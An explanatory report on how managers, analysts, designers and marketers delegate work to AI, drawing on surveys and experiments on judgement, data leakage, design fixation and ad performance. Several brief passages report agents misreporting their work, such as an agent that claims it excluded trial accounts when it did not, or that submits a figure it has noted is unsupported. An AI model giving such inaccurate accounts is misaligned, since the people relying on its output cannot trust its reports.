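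Product Focus, a firm that trains product managers, surveyed 677 product people in 40 countries, mostly in Europe, between October 2025 and January 2026. The share using AI frequently or very frequently had risen to 69%, from 49% a year earlier. Only about 6% relied more on AI than on their own expertise, and 85% used that expertise to check AI's answers. These results are more reassuring than GoTo's finding that 28% of employees trusted AI more than their own judgement, although the two surveys asked different people different questions.

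Expert product managers do not catch every error. One respondent received an analysis that left out the company's four largest competitors. A product manager should notice that omission, but might not know that a small competitor in the list is fictional. Another respondent described ChatGPT drafts that became official documents without anyone reading them carefully. A senior colleague later found that they were full of nonsense.

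### Research, specifications and prototypes

Late in 2025, product managers still found AI most useful for producing documents, messages and prototypes. In *AI tools are overdelivering*, Segal and Rachitsky (2025) asked 1,750 tech workers where AI gave them the most value. Among product managers, 21.5% named specifications, 19.8% prototypes, and 18.5% emails and presentations. Only 4.7% named user research, and 1.1% named ideas for the roadmap, the plan of what to build next. These figures count only each person's most valuable use, so many more than 1.1% may have asked a model for roadmap ideas. Nearly a third of product managers wanted user research to be their main use in future.

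Atlassian's *The future of product craft* describes a product team that used an agent to do in one afternoon the research that usually took two weeks. The agent combined support records, customer ratings and product usage data, and the team judged the findings as good as usual. Atlassian makes software for such teams, so it has a reason to publicise success. This kind of research can also miss things. Customers who left without complaining do not appear in support records, and interviewing them might reveal something that no agent could extract from the existing data.

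Every's *Claude Code for Product Managers* describes a product manager who gave Claude a detailed roadmap, a library of user feedback and recent usage reports. Within minutes, Claude wrote about 100 tickets (work orders for engineers) and ranked them by priority, a job that had once taken days or weeks. The product manager thought the tickets were clearer than their own and the ranking less biased, because Claude had no pet features. This is a single favourable account, but it is plausible because the manager had already decided what to build, which gave Claude good material to work from. Delegating the ranking handed over more judgement, and even without pet features, a model can give too much weight to the customers who write in most often.

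Anthropic's *Product development in the agentic era* gives a similar account from one of the company's own product managers, who uses agents for the work around launches and spends the time saved with customers and on ambiguous problems. If that is typical, delegation could give product managers more practice in judgement, though Anthropic sells the agents and so has an interest in presenting them favourably.

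Mistakes in a specification can also spread faster when agents act on it. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* warns that a vague requirement can lead to plausible but wrong tickets, prototypes, tests and code. In the accounting example, agents might build and test a payment scheduler that silently skips failed payments, and every test would pass because the tests came from the same specification. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) found that a model's business decisions improved after someone resolved the ambiguities in the request, especially in keeping to the stated constraints.

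### Are the documents any good?

Models compare fairly well with people on routine requirements. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) summarises a study by Krishna and colleagues in which GPT-4 and an older open model wrote specifications about as complete and consistent as those of entry-level engineers. It also covers a study by Mircea and colleagues in which a model's revisions made people's own requirements clearer and closer to what they wanted.

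In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) compared user stories written by models, domain experts and students. A user story is a short requirement written from the user's side, such as "as a customer, I want to schedule a payment so that I don't miss a due date". The models matched people in coverage and style, but their stories were less varied and creative and less often met the criteria for acceptable quality. The models in these studies are now well behind the best available, so the results probably understate what a product manager can get from a model today.

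Product managers can ask another model to check the document, but the evidence on how well this works conflicts. Quattrocchi and colleagues found that models could judge user stories reliably when given clear criteria. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested models on requirements for engineered systems and found that they were better at avoiding false alarms than at finding real flaws, and that newer generations did not consistently beat older ones. The results may differ because some flaws take more context to detect than others. A model can identify an ambiguous sentence from its wording, but it needs information about the customers to tell whether a feature is pointless.

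People are not necessarily good at spotting bad specifications either. Segal and Rachitsky remark that bad code is easier to spot. Code can crash on the day someone writes it, but a team may follow a poor specification exactly and learn months later that nobody wanted the product.

That delay may help explain why 97% of respondents to the Product Focus survey said AI had improved their personal productivity, but only 64% said it had improved their product's results, such as revenue or time to market. In a follow-up, Product Focus found that 44% of those who had five favourable working conditions reported significantly better results from AI, compared with 9% of the rest. Only 8% of respondents, or about 54 people, had all five conditions. Well-run companies may simply get better results whatever tools they use.

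### Does heavy use weaken managers' judgement?

*How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) found that 82% of tech workers thought AI was making them at least moderately better at their jobs. In their written answers, however, many described producing more rather than better work, and some thought their judgement was getting worse. One wrote, "I don't think hard enough anymore". The comments are a reason to investigate, but people may feel less sharp because they are tired, and more than half of the respondents reported significant burnout.

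*A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI*, published by Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues in the Academy of Management Review in 2026, is the study behind the HR Dive report on "epistemic de-skilling". It offers an explanation of how judgement might weaken. "Phronesis" is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. In an interview with Dunham (2026), *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, Lindebaum singled out two habits that could erode it: consulting a chatbot instead of brainstorming with colleagues, and asking it to solve a problem instead of talking to the people involved. Each time, the manager misses a little first-hand experience that could have informed later decisions.

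Lindebaum's group expects the opposite effect where managers must justify their decisions. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully*, a press release on the study, when a model fails to explain its answer, an accountable manager can be pushed to work out the reasons herself. Microsoft's product managers felt strongly accountable, which should protect them if the theory is right. But Pete Dusché, a leadership consultant whom Dunham interviewed, points out that accountability and time pressure can occur together, and the theory does not establish which would have the stronger effect. The theory describes what might happen and includes no measurements of managers who used AI heavily for a year.

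In *Hall of Mirrors*, Leifer, a software engineer, describes an experience that resembles the second of Lindebaum's habits. Leifer's new boss interrupted a call about the product roadmap after 45 minutes, pasted the transcript into Claude and asked it where each of them was right and wrong. The two then read the answer aloud, point by point. The boss also gave Leifer's written advice to the model and sent back its replies. Leifer started using AI to avoid making remarks that the boss's AI might criticize.

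This is one employee's side of the story, and Leifer has revised it since first posting it on 2 June 2026 as *Cave of Forgotten Dreams*. Belshaw's *AI ventriloquism* quotes a since-removed passage from the first version, which says the boss "had reached for AI as the painless way to make decisions". That version also calls him a good guy who was open about what he was doing. By Leifer's account, the company dropped its old product roadmap and turned everything towards AI. Leifer does not say how that worked out for the business, so the decision may have been fine. The effect on staff advice is more worrying, because a manager whose staff write to please his model has less honest information to judge with and may not know it.

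Experiments have tested how managers decide when they can consult a model, which is easier to measure than a slow loss of judgement. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. But everyone forecast the same share, and the optimists might have been more accurate if its price had risen sharply, so the finding about overconfidence is more useful than the one about accuracy.

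A larger trial, *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 976 managers to work on strategy with GPT-4o, with a purpose-built system of several AI agents, or without AI. More experienced managers produced better strategies with AI and did not become overconfident. Highly educated managers became more overconfident and complacent, especially with agents that reasoned the way these managers had learned to. The trial randomised the tools but not experience or education, so something else experienced managers have in common could explain their gains.

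If experience is the reason, people who have spent years exercising their judgement are best placed to delegate some of it. Product Focus' respondents also had the impression that the worst failures in their own offices consistently involved an inexperienced product manager who hadn't checked the output.

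## Data analysis that its author cannot check

Someone who delegates a data analysis often can't read the code behind it and sees only a number or a chart. A product manager who delegates a specification can at least read it and notice that it doesn't cover failed payments.

A computer stops with an error message if the code refers to a missing file, but gives no warning if the code answers a different question from the one the user asked. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that reports total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer, and one that says it excluded trial accounts when its query included them. Mathematicians have software that can check whether a proof is valid. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that physicists have nothing like this for their data analyses, and that checking a complex analysis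 can be as hard as writing it.

Most of the failures that researchers have examined come with no warning. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines 580 runs in which a data analysis agent scored zero despite repeatedly checking its own work. In 405 of them (70%), the agent reported no problem and returned a wrong result that looked normal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It instead paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows. A user who expected five rows would notice the mistake without reading any code, but many errors are not visible in the result.

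Agents have trouble noticing silent errors too. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials where a tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so they probably flagged some of the wrong values by chance.

### A 99% score that means nothing

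The numbers in this example are invented. A subscription company has 10,000 customers and loses about 1,000 a year. A marketing manager gives an agent last year's customer records and asks for a predictor, a program that estimates from a customer's record whether they will leave. The company plans to offer a discount to customers who are likely to leave.

The agent builds the predictor from 8,000 of the records and tests it on the other 2,000, which is standard practice. Of those 2,000 customers, 200 left. One column in the records holds a "closure code", which staff enter when they process a cancellation. They entered it for 180 of the 200 customers who left and forgot it for the other 20. The column is blank for all 1,800 customers who stayed. The predictor relies on this column alone, predicting that a customer will leave if it contains a code and stay if it is blank. It is right about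 180 + 1,800 = 1,980 of the 2,000 customers, or 99%.

In January, the manager runs the predictor on the company's 10,000 current customers. None has a closure code, because none has left yet, so the predictor flags nobody as at risk. During the year, 1,000 customers leave without getting the discount. The predictor is still 90% accurate, because it was right about the 9,000 who stayed.

The predictor learned from information that nobody will have when they need the prediction, a mistake statisticians call data leakage. Testing on separate records did not reveal it because those records had the same column.

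An experienced analyst would have checked whether the information in each column would have been available on the day of the prediction. She would also have distrusted the 99%, because people cancel for many reasons that no company records. Suppose she removes the closure code and uses the records as they stood before anyone left. Her predictor flags 1,000 customers, of whom 350 leave. It wrongly flags 650 customers and misses 650 leavers, so its accuracy is 87%, lower than the useless predictor's 90%. But the company now reaches 350 customers who are about to leave, compared with about 100 if it had picked 1,000 customers at random.

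Her question requires no programming. The marketing manager may know better than a data scientist when staff enter closure codes, but has to realise that the timing matters.

### Twenty professionals and a hiring test

A related error appeared when Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals a task that a large US software company had used to hire data scientists. The participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. They had 30 minutes and the help of an agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Job applicants had spent up to several days on the task without AI.

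Participants had to build a first version of a tool that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to create a substitute for that record. When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it created the substitute from the same columns that it then used for prediction. An agent might, for instance, label people who work long hours as leavers and then find that long hours predict leaving. The resulting accuracy of about 90% or more therefore didn't show that the tool could predict who would leave.

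Of the 20 participants, 15 got as far as a trained predictor and so could have made this error. Eleven of them handed in work that contained it. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid analysis. Those with more data science expertise more often split the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, and they finished less of the task. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better.

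The researchers designed the task to produce this failure, so 11 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often it happens in offices. The short time limit also forced people to choose between finishing and understanding. With only 20 participants, other differences between people could easily explain the links between expertise, delegation and results, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test. The study does show that a written warning about the data did not protect most of the people who built a predictor.

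### Consultants doing data science in 2024

BCG had already studied how its consultants used GPT-4 on familiar kinds of work. In March and April 2024, it worked with researchers from Boston University and OpenAI to test whether consultants could use the model for work they had not trained for. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports the results.

The researchers randomly assigned almost 1,000 consultants to two groups. One group got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it for technical problems. The other got a lesson in using resources such as Google and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Each person had two of three tasks to do, with up to 90 minutes for each, and 487 people submitted both. More than 60% had never written code or knew only the basics.

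- Coding: write Python code to clean and combine two data files, then find the five customers with the highest average cost.
- Statistics: find the mistakes in a flawed analysis plan of the kind a model might write, interpret charts and calculate probabilities.
- Prediction: use past results of international football matches to estimate how predictable each match was, as the basis for an investment strategy.

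The tasks were designed so that ChatGPT could help with them but would give a wrong answer if the consultant left everything to it. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how far each group's average fell below the data scientists' average.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points | 14 points |
| Statistics | 32 points | 12 points |
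| Prediction | 43 points | 26 points |

These gains are large, but the lesson in using ChatGPT may account for part of them. The remaining 14-point gap on coding could be due to chance. People with ChatGPT also finished the coding task about 9 minutes sooner and the prediction task about 14 minutes sooner. Those who could already code came within 5 points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics.

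The coding score measures how many of ten necessary steps a person got right, so someone who gets nine right but leaves in the duplicate orders may still name the wrong five customers. Wiles and colleagues had planned to count correct final answers, but nobody without ChatGPT produced one in the time allowed, and only five of the 167 people with it did. The prediction task had no single right answer, so its score measures how closely a consultant's answer resembled one of the data scientists' answers, and a good but unusual method would lose points.

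Afterwards, everyone answered five questions on coding, probability and machine learning without using ChatGPT. The group that had used it earlier did no better overall. About 35% of each group correctly answered a question on filtering data in Python. On the other four questions, the ChatGPT group's results ranged from 7.5 points worse to 5 points better.

There is no sign that the consultants could do more on their own, but the test was weak. It had only five questions, and 91% of the comparison group already knew the answer to one of them, about tossing a coin. Nobody had to repeat a task unaided. The comparison group had also just spent a couple of hours on the same tasks, so equal scores may mean that both groups learned a little.

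The ChatGPT group was also more overconfident in the tool afterwards. The researchers asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve four problems that it almost never solved, such as choosing the next move in noughts and crosses. People who had used ChatGPT put the chances 5 to 10 points higher than the others did.

BCG called the results "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether generative AI can help employees do tasks they didn't know how to do. That is a fair description of the steps the employees completed, but a less fair one of their final answers. Most of the researchers worked for BCG or OpenAI, and BCG also paid Wiles as a consultant.

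The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because current agents can write code, run it and fix its errors without help. But it is still necessary to test people's knowledge separately, since someone can do a task well with assistance without having learned how to do it.

### What analysts check

Analysts who know their subject often check an agent's work against something outside the analysis. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. All ten looked at images to judge the results. For example, a biologist can overlay the agent's cell boundaries on the original image to see whether they follow real cells.

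Checking the agent's work was often awkward. The agent produced 75 charts and pictures across the ten sessions, and none of them let the biologist zoom in or switch markers on and off. Four people opened the data in napari, an image viewer they already knew. Another asked for napari but never got it to work. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing while it ran. One doctoral researcher asked it to remove background signal from an image, then decided to stop it because it kept running after returning the image. The researcher read through its files and logs, then opened the image in napari and found that the agent had removed the background correctly.

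Analysts also differ in what they check. Hugie and colleagues describe an earlier study by Gu and colleagues in which 22 analysts checked AI-made analyses. Those comfortable with code read the code, while others relied on plain-language explanations or went back to the original data. Relying on an explanation is the weakest of these checks if the agent can say it excluded trial accounts when it didn't.

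The study of biologists recorded how they checked but not how many errors they missed. The biologists could also look at the cell, an advantage that many office workers lack. A marketing manager, for example, has no picture that shows whether a customer was about to leave.

### When several answers are defensible

Checking for mistakes does not settle every disagreement between analyses. In a study led by Silberzahn, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The teams had made different but reasonable choices, such as which other facts to take into account.

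Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the one on referees, with four models. Agents with the same data and question often reached opposite conclusions. Agents encouraged to search for an analysis that supported the hypothesis supported it more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made much less difference.

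A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses, including more than half of those from agents told to look for support. This narrowed the gap between the prompts but didn't close it. The auditor was also a language model, so its verdicts may be wrong too. An employee who keeps asking an agent for a more convincing result could, without intending to cheat, end up in much the same position as the researchers' most extreme group.

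Two analyses of the same data can give opposite answers and both be correct. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents studied the same stock market data. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it shrank by 4.6% a year. Both can be true if the average share price rises. A manager who gets only one of these figures may not realise that the agent made a choice. The choice can also depend on which model the manager uses. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one family of methods, while all of those running Claude Opus used another.

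Running the analysis again can reveal some of this variation. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed even between runs with identical settings, and recommends running each task many times. This is easy with agents, whereas Silberzahn's study needed 29 teams of people. Bertran and colleagues see this as a benefit, because analysts could routinely show how much a conclusion depends on the choices behind it.

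However, agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because all fifty runs may have overlooked the same option. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared two coding agents with teams of researchers who had analysed the same data on immigration and social policy. It found 32 analytical choices that the researchers had made and neither agent ever did. Several were about including particular eastern European countries.

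### How well current agents do

Agents do very well on some older tests. The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, which tests how well agents write database queries, has risen from 23.8% to 96.7%. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are too simple, and present a harder one built at the company TextQL. They simulated a New York food delivery business with 81 million orders and spread its records over 235 tables. Agents had to do 210 tasks, such as forecasting couriers' pay or banning fraudulent accounts. Because the business is simulated, the researchers know the true answers and can calculate how much each decision would earn or lose.

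Claude Opus 5.5 did best of 14 models available in September 2026, scoring at least 95 out of 100 on 34.8% of the jobs and averaging 59.5. Many of the failed attempts applied sound methods to the wrong problem.

One job was to cut $9.6 million from couriers' bonuses. The business pays these bonuses to avoid paying higher "surge" rates at busy times, but the basic version of the request did not mention this. GPT-6 Astra carefully worked out where bonuses bought the fewest hours of work and cut them there. Its plan would have lost $86,281, while an equal cut everywhere would have saved about $400,000. Claude Opus 5.5 found the link to surge pay in the data, and its plan would have saved $3.09 million out of a possible $3.12 million.

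Another job was to count the location reports sent by couriers' phones. The phones sent one every half hour, but the records included only one an hour. Of 47 completed attempts, 46 got the count wrong. GPT-6 Astra noted that its figure did not establish how many reports the phones had sent, then submitted it anyway. The agents' forecasts were also overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time contained it only 44.8% of the time.

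A real company's records would be messier, so agents might do worse with them. But 95 out of 100 is a strict pass mark, and each model had only one attempt at each job per setting. The test compares agents with one another, so it can't show whether a human analyst would have done better.

### The case for delegating analysis

Human analysts also make many mistakes. An audit by Jin and colleagues, cited by Tomitsuka and colleagues, found errors in 62.8% of the reference answers released with Spider 2.0-Snow, most often because the people who prepared them had misread the data or how it was organised. Those people were writing an answer key, so they had more reason to be careful than an analyst rushing to finish a report.

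Direct comparisons between people and agents give mixed results. Yan and colleagues tested their own system, RADAR, which blocks doubtful steps before they run, on 104 tasks from six fields. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored 0.738, close to the 0.768 that human experts had scored in an earlier study. It beat the experts in three fields but scored only 0.667 in biomedicine, where they had a perfect score. Other agents using the same model scored between 0.221 and 0.610, so performance depends heavily on the software around the model. The model cost $1.24 for all 104 tasks. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) found that experts did better on average than a leading model on a data analysis task, and the experts' results varied less.

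A good agent may therefore already make fewer mistakes than an analyst who has an hour to do a day's work, although these comparisons don't test that directly. The analyst's advantage is that she usually knows which checks she skipped and can warn her manager.

Many people also have no analyst to turn to. BCG Henderson Institute's *Gen AI Increases Productivity and Expands Capabilities* (2024) examines whether AI can broaden the range of tasks people can do. It did for some of the biologists, who used Claude Science for work they could not have done alone. Without an agent's analysis of donations, the manager of a small charity may have to guess. An imperfect analysis is probably better than a guess for deciding which donors to phone first, where a mistake means a few wasted calls, but it is a poorer basis for closing a branch.

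People who can't check the code can still improve the result by explaining what the analysis is for. When Tomitsuka and colleagues added to the request the purpose of the courier bonuses and the fact that the data included cases where the business had withheld them at random, the average score on those jobs rose from 18.5 to 61.7. A manager who can't code could have explained the purpose of the bonuses.

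## Designers and marketers who start from the model's ideas

A manager who commissions a poster or slogan can see all of it, whereas one who delegates a data analysis may see only a number. But the finished poster or slogan doesn't show the manager which ideas the designer never considered.

Suppose a local history museum asks a designer for a poster that will attract more teenagers. Her judgement starts with the brief. The museum closes at four, half an hour after school ends, so she might ask whether a poster is what it needs. She also has to reject the idea many designers would think of in the first minute, perhaps a suit of armour wearing headphones. She has to know teenagers well enough to guess that slang on the poster would make them cringe. There is no rule for any of these decisions, and two good designers could make them differently.

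A language model can suggest ideas for twenty posters in a few seconds, and an image generator can draw them. The designer still chooses, but from the model's ideas instead of her own.

### How an early idea narrows the search

Design fixation means sticking to a limited set of ideas without realising it, and so exploring fewer alternatives. *FocusGen* (2026), a paper on a tool for exploring visual designs, notes that fixation affects experts as well as novices. Designers also hold on to concrete examples more strongly than abstract ones, according to research reviewed in *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025).

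The museum's designer might begin by asking the model for an image and get a polished picture of the armour in headphones. She changes the colours, then replaces the suit with a helmet and the headphones with a games controller. After an hour she has thirty versions and feels that she has explored widely, but every one combines an old object with a new gadget. She never thinks to look in the museum's archive, which has photographs of local teenagers at a roller disco in 1979. A colleague's vague suggestion to "make the past feel familiar" would have constrained her less, because she would have had to work out what it meant.

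*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) reports an experiment from the early years of image generators. Designers sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar, the picture that represents it on screen. One group had no source of inspiration, another could use Google Image Search, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney. The Midjourney group showed the most fixation. According to the summary in *Inkspire* (2025), they also had fewer ideas, which were less varied and less original.

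*Inkspire* describes the wider evidence as contradictory. DesignAID, a tool that combines a language model with an image generator, inspired people more than search-based tools did, but they found its ideas less valuable. In another study, designers explored little because they had trouble describing pictures in words. This is probably less of a problem now, because newer generators follow instructions better. However, better pictures may not reduce fixation, and could increase it if designers find polished images harder to abandon.

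The models' own ideas may be narrow too. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) applies the concept of design fixation to the generators themselves and examines how it affects the people who develop ideas with them. If a generator keeps producing the same few designs, asking it for more will not help much.

People who start from a model's ideas often feel that it widens their range. Design students in *SuperSkillsStack* (2026) said that AI gave them more ideas and helped them get past creative blocks. One group found the suggestions generic but useful as something to agree or disagree with. Generic suggestions may well help a student who has no ideas, but they may also lead a designer who already has several to drop some of them. Students can't know what ideas they would have had without the model, so an experiment with a comparison group gives better evidence on variety.

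Research on fixation from before image generators suggests reducing it by showing designers less complete or more distantly related examples, changing when they see them, or repeatedly reminding them of the risk. The museum's designer could sketch ten ideas before she opens the generator.

### What designers say about control and skill

*AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (2026) reviews several studies of how designers work with AI. One 2024 study covered 20 user-experience (UX) designers, who plan how people use websites and apps. Experienced designers saw AI as an assistant, while juniors risked losing skills. *Usable but Conventional* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study and adds that the experienced designers trusted their own originality and empathy and expected to keep final control, while the concerns were about novices. Microsoft's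 product managers also tended to be more confident in themselves than in their colleagues.

In a more recent study covered by the same review, 20 expert industrial designers, who design physical products, reported pressure to work faster and a risk of handing small decisions to the tool. A designer who accepts a generated handle, hinge and lid for a kettle may still feel in charge of the design after handing over much of it.

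The UX designers in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) were divided about AI. One said that it made them "10 times better". Junior designers worried that they were no longer using basic "muscles". Another participant feared becoming unnecessary after automating much of their work, including transcribing user interviews and drawing insights from them. Transcription takes little judgement, but UX designers get to know their users by deciding what matters in an interview.

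Students at the Politecnico di Milano seem more relaxed about using AI. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) surveyed them in the 2025/26 academic year, and only 31% reported losing ownership or creative agency when they used it. They said they systematically corrected and improved its output, and they used it less often for images, prototypes and scenarios of how people would use a product. If these answers are accurate, the students delegated relatively little of the creative work. But 63% also said that speed was a key reason for using AI, and students have an obvious reason to overstate to their university how carefully they check its output.

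Like the surveys of office workers and product managers, these studies record opinions about skill and did not test it.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* provides better evidence on the quality of the work. It reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In one-day workshops, 791 professionals developed ideas for new products, packaging or marketing to meet real needs in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The company promised to show the best proposals to senior managers, so people had a reason to try hard.

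Experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing whether people had worked alone or in pairs, or used AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored about 6% higher, and both individuals and pairs with AI scored about 10% higher. One person with AI therefore did roughly as well as two people without it. It is less certain that AI helped pairs, because the gap between pairs with and without it could easily be due to chance.

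AI more than doubled the length of the proposals, but the experts were probably not just rewarding length. Among participants without AI, longer proposals did not score higher. Participants also had to produce five short ideas before choosing one to develop, and those with AI had better ideas even at that stage.

People with AI seem to have been worse at choosing among their ideas, however. They picked their best idea about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Picking at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the model's praise may have discouraged criticism, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not worked them out themselves. People with AI still chose better ideas on average, because their whole set was better.

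People with AI were also about nine percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, an exception to the worry that AI makes people overconfident.

In many participants' final proposals, more than 75% of the sentences closely matched the model's output, while other participants kept none of its text. This overlap is the experiment's closest measure of near-total delegation, but someone who kept most of the model's text may have spent an hour challenging its answers first.

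The experiment did not measure sales, because the researchers could not observe what happened to the ideas afterwards. Procter & Gamble gave money to a Harvard institute that supported the work, and had earlier paid one of the researchers as a consultant. Random assignment and blind scoring make these ties less of a concern.

### Advertisements shown to real people

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with another participant or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Like a human partner, the agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit ads. The participants were members of the American public, not professional marketers, and were paid $9 each, with a chance of winning a $100 prize.

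People with an agent made 50% more ads per person, although two people together made more than one person with an agent. A separate group of 1,168 people then rated the ads on a seven-point scale. Text made with an agent scored about 0.32 points higher, but images made with one scored about 0.14 points lower. The raters said they were equally likely to click on either kind of ad.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in January and February 2025. X showed them almost five million times, and people clicked 7,546 times. Ads made with an agent did no better or worse on click rate, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. The estimates make a difference in click rate of more than about 6% in either direction unlikely.

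Ads with better text got about 3.5% more clicks for each extra point. The agent improved the text by only a third of a point, which comes to about 1% more clicks, or roughly one extra click for every 70,000 times X showed an ad. Ju and Aral rightly argue that the overall result hides this gain, but an advertiser would hardly notice it.

The more important saving could be in labour, since ads made by one person with an agent performed as well as ads made by two people. But nobody in the trial worked alone without AI. One person without AI might have done just as well, and would also have saved the time that pairs spent discussing headlines.

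People in the trial who worked with an agent left 58% of the text to it, compared with an average of 50% between human partners, and made 73% fewer edits themselves. Among those with an agent, people who delegated more got better ratings for their text but made fewer ads, and the ads were more alike. People who kept their messages to the task made more and better ads, with no loss of variety. Ju and Aral did not randomly assign these habits, so people who were better at the task may have given better instructions. Someone who delegates 58% of the text but keeps sending instructions is still doing much of the thinking.

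The models in the trial are now old, and the weakness in images may have gone.

A later experiment found a much larger advantage for AI. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system in which a model proposed variants of ads that people had written. In a live test of 50 versions, the six most successful were all AI-refined, and the best of them got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written ad. That figure probably overstates the true difference, because the winner of a large test has usually benefited from luck. The AI versions also had more chances to win if they outnumbered the human ones, but luck is unlikely to explain why they took all six top places.

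A firm that can test fifty ads on its customers has less need for a marketer who can guess what they like, though it can't test fifty logos in the same way. Someone still has to decide what counts as success, because an ad that promises too much may get many clicks but also lead to refunds.

In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants also preferred the AI's ads to human-written ones, by 59.1% to 40.9%, when both used standard methods of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or scarcity. The preference held even when people correctly identified an ad as AI-made. When ads were tailored to the reader's personality, the model only matched the human experts. People may prefer an ad without buying the product, and the experiment on X measured clicks and reading time, so neither study shows the effect on sales.

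### Better work that is more alike

Ju and Aral measured variety by converting the text of each ad into numbers that represent its meaning, then calculating how far each ad was from its group's average. Ads made with an agent were closer to the average. At Procter & Gamble, proposals made with AI also resembled one another more, as did the BCG consultants' ideas for shoes. *FocusGen* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved each person's creative work but made different people's work more alike. Finding the same pattern in such different tasks is fairly strong evidence that the loss of variety is real.

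Similarity between ideas might matter when a client will use only the best one. Suppose ten agencies pitch to a toothpaste company. In this invented example, pitches made without AI score an average of 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The best of ten is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the company can expect a winning score of about 5 + 1.54 × 1.5 = 7.3. With AI, the average rises to 6, but the standard deviation falls to 0.7 because the agencies have similar ideas. The expected winning score is then about 6 + 1.54 × 0.7 = 7.1, so the company is slightly worse off even though the average pitch is better.

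This did not happen at Procter & Gamble. The gap between a participant's best and worst ideas was about the same with and without AI, and around 15% of the pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with about 6% of people working alone without it. Proposals can be similar in content and still differ in quality. The company did not obviously lose anything that day, although it might if its staff returned to the same few themes every year.

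Advertising has a further problem, because an ad has to stand out from the others people see. Ju and Aral's trial could not test whether ads did so, because it put five ads in each campaign and gave each campaign its own set of postcodes, so few people would have seen many of the ads. All the ads also promoted the same report, whereas in a real market ten competing toothpaste brands might all use a picture of the same kind of smiling family.

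For some work, sameness is an advantage. The conventional design that *Usable but Conventional* found in AI-made interface prototypes would suit a checkout page, because shoppers want the payment button where they expect it, but it would be a fault in the museum's poster.

An individual designer has little reason to protect variety across her field. If starting from the model's idea improves her own pitch, she benefits, while clients and audiences who see everyone's work get less variety. A company that employs many designers has more reason to care. Ju and Aral suggest that teams brainstorm without AI before bringing in an agent. This fits the research on when designers see examples, but their trial did not test it.

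### The case of Tim Metz

These experiments compared people working with and without AI, or AI's work with people's. None compared marketers who hand over nearly a whole job with marketers who use the model as an aid. The evidence on that kind of delegation in design and marketing is mostly personal accounts.

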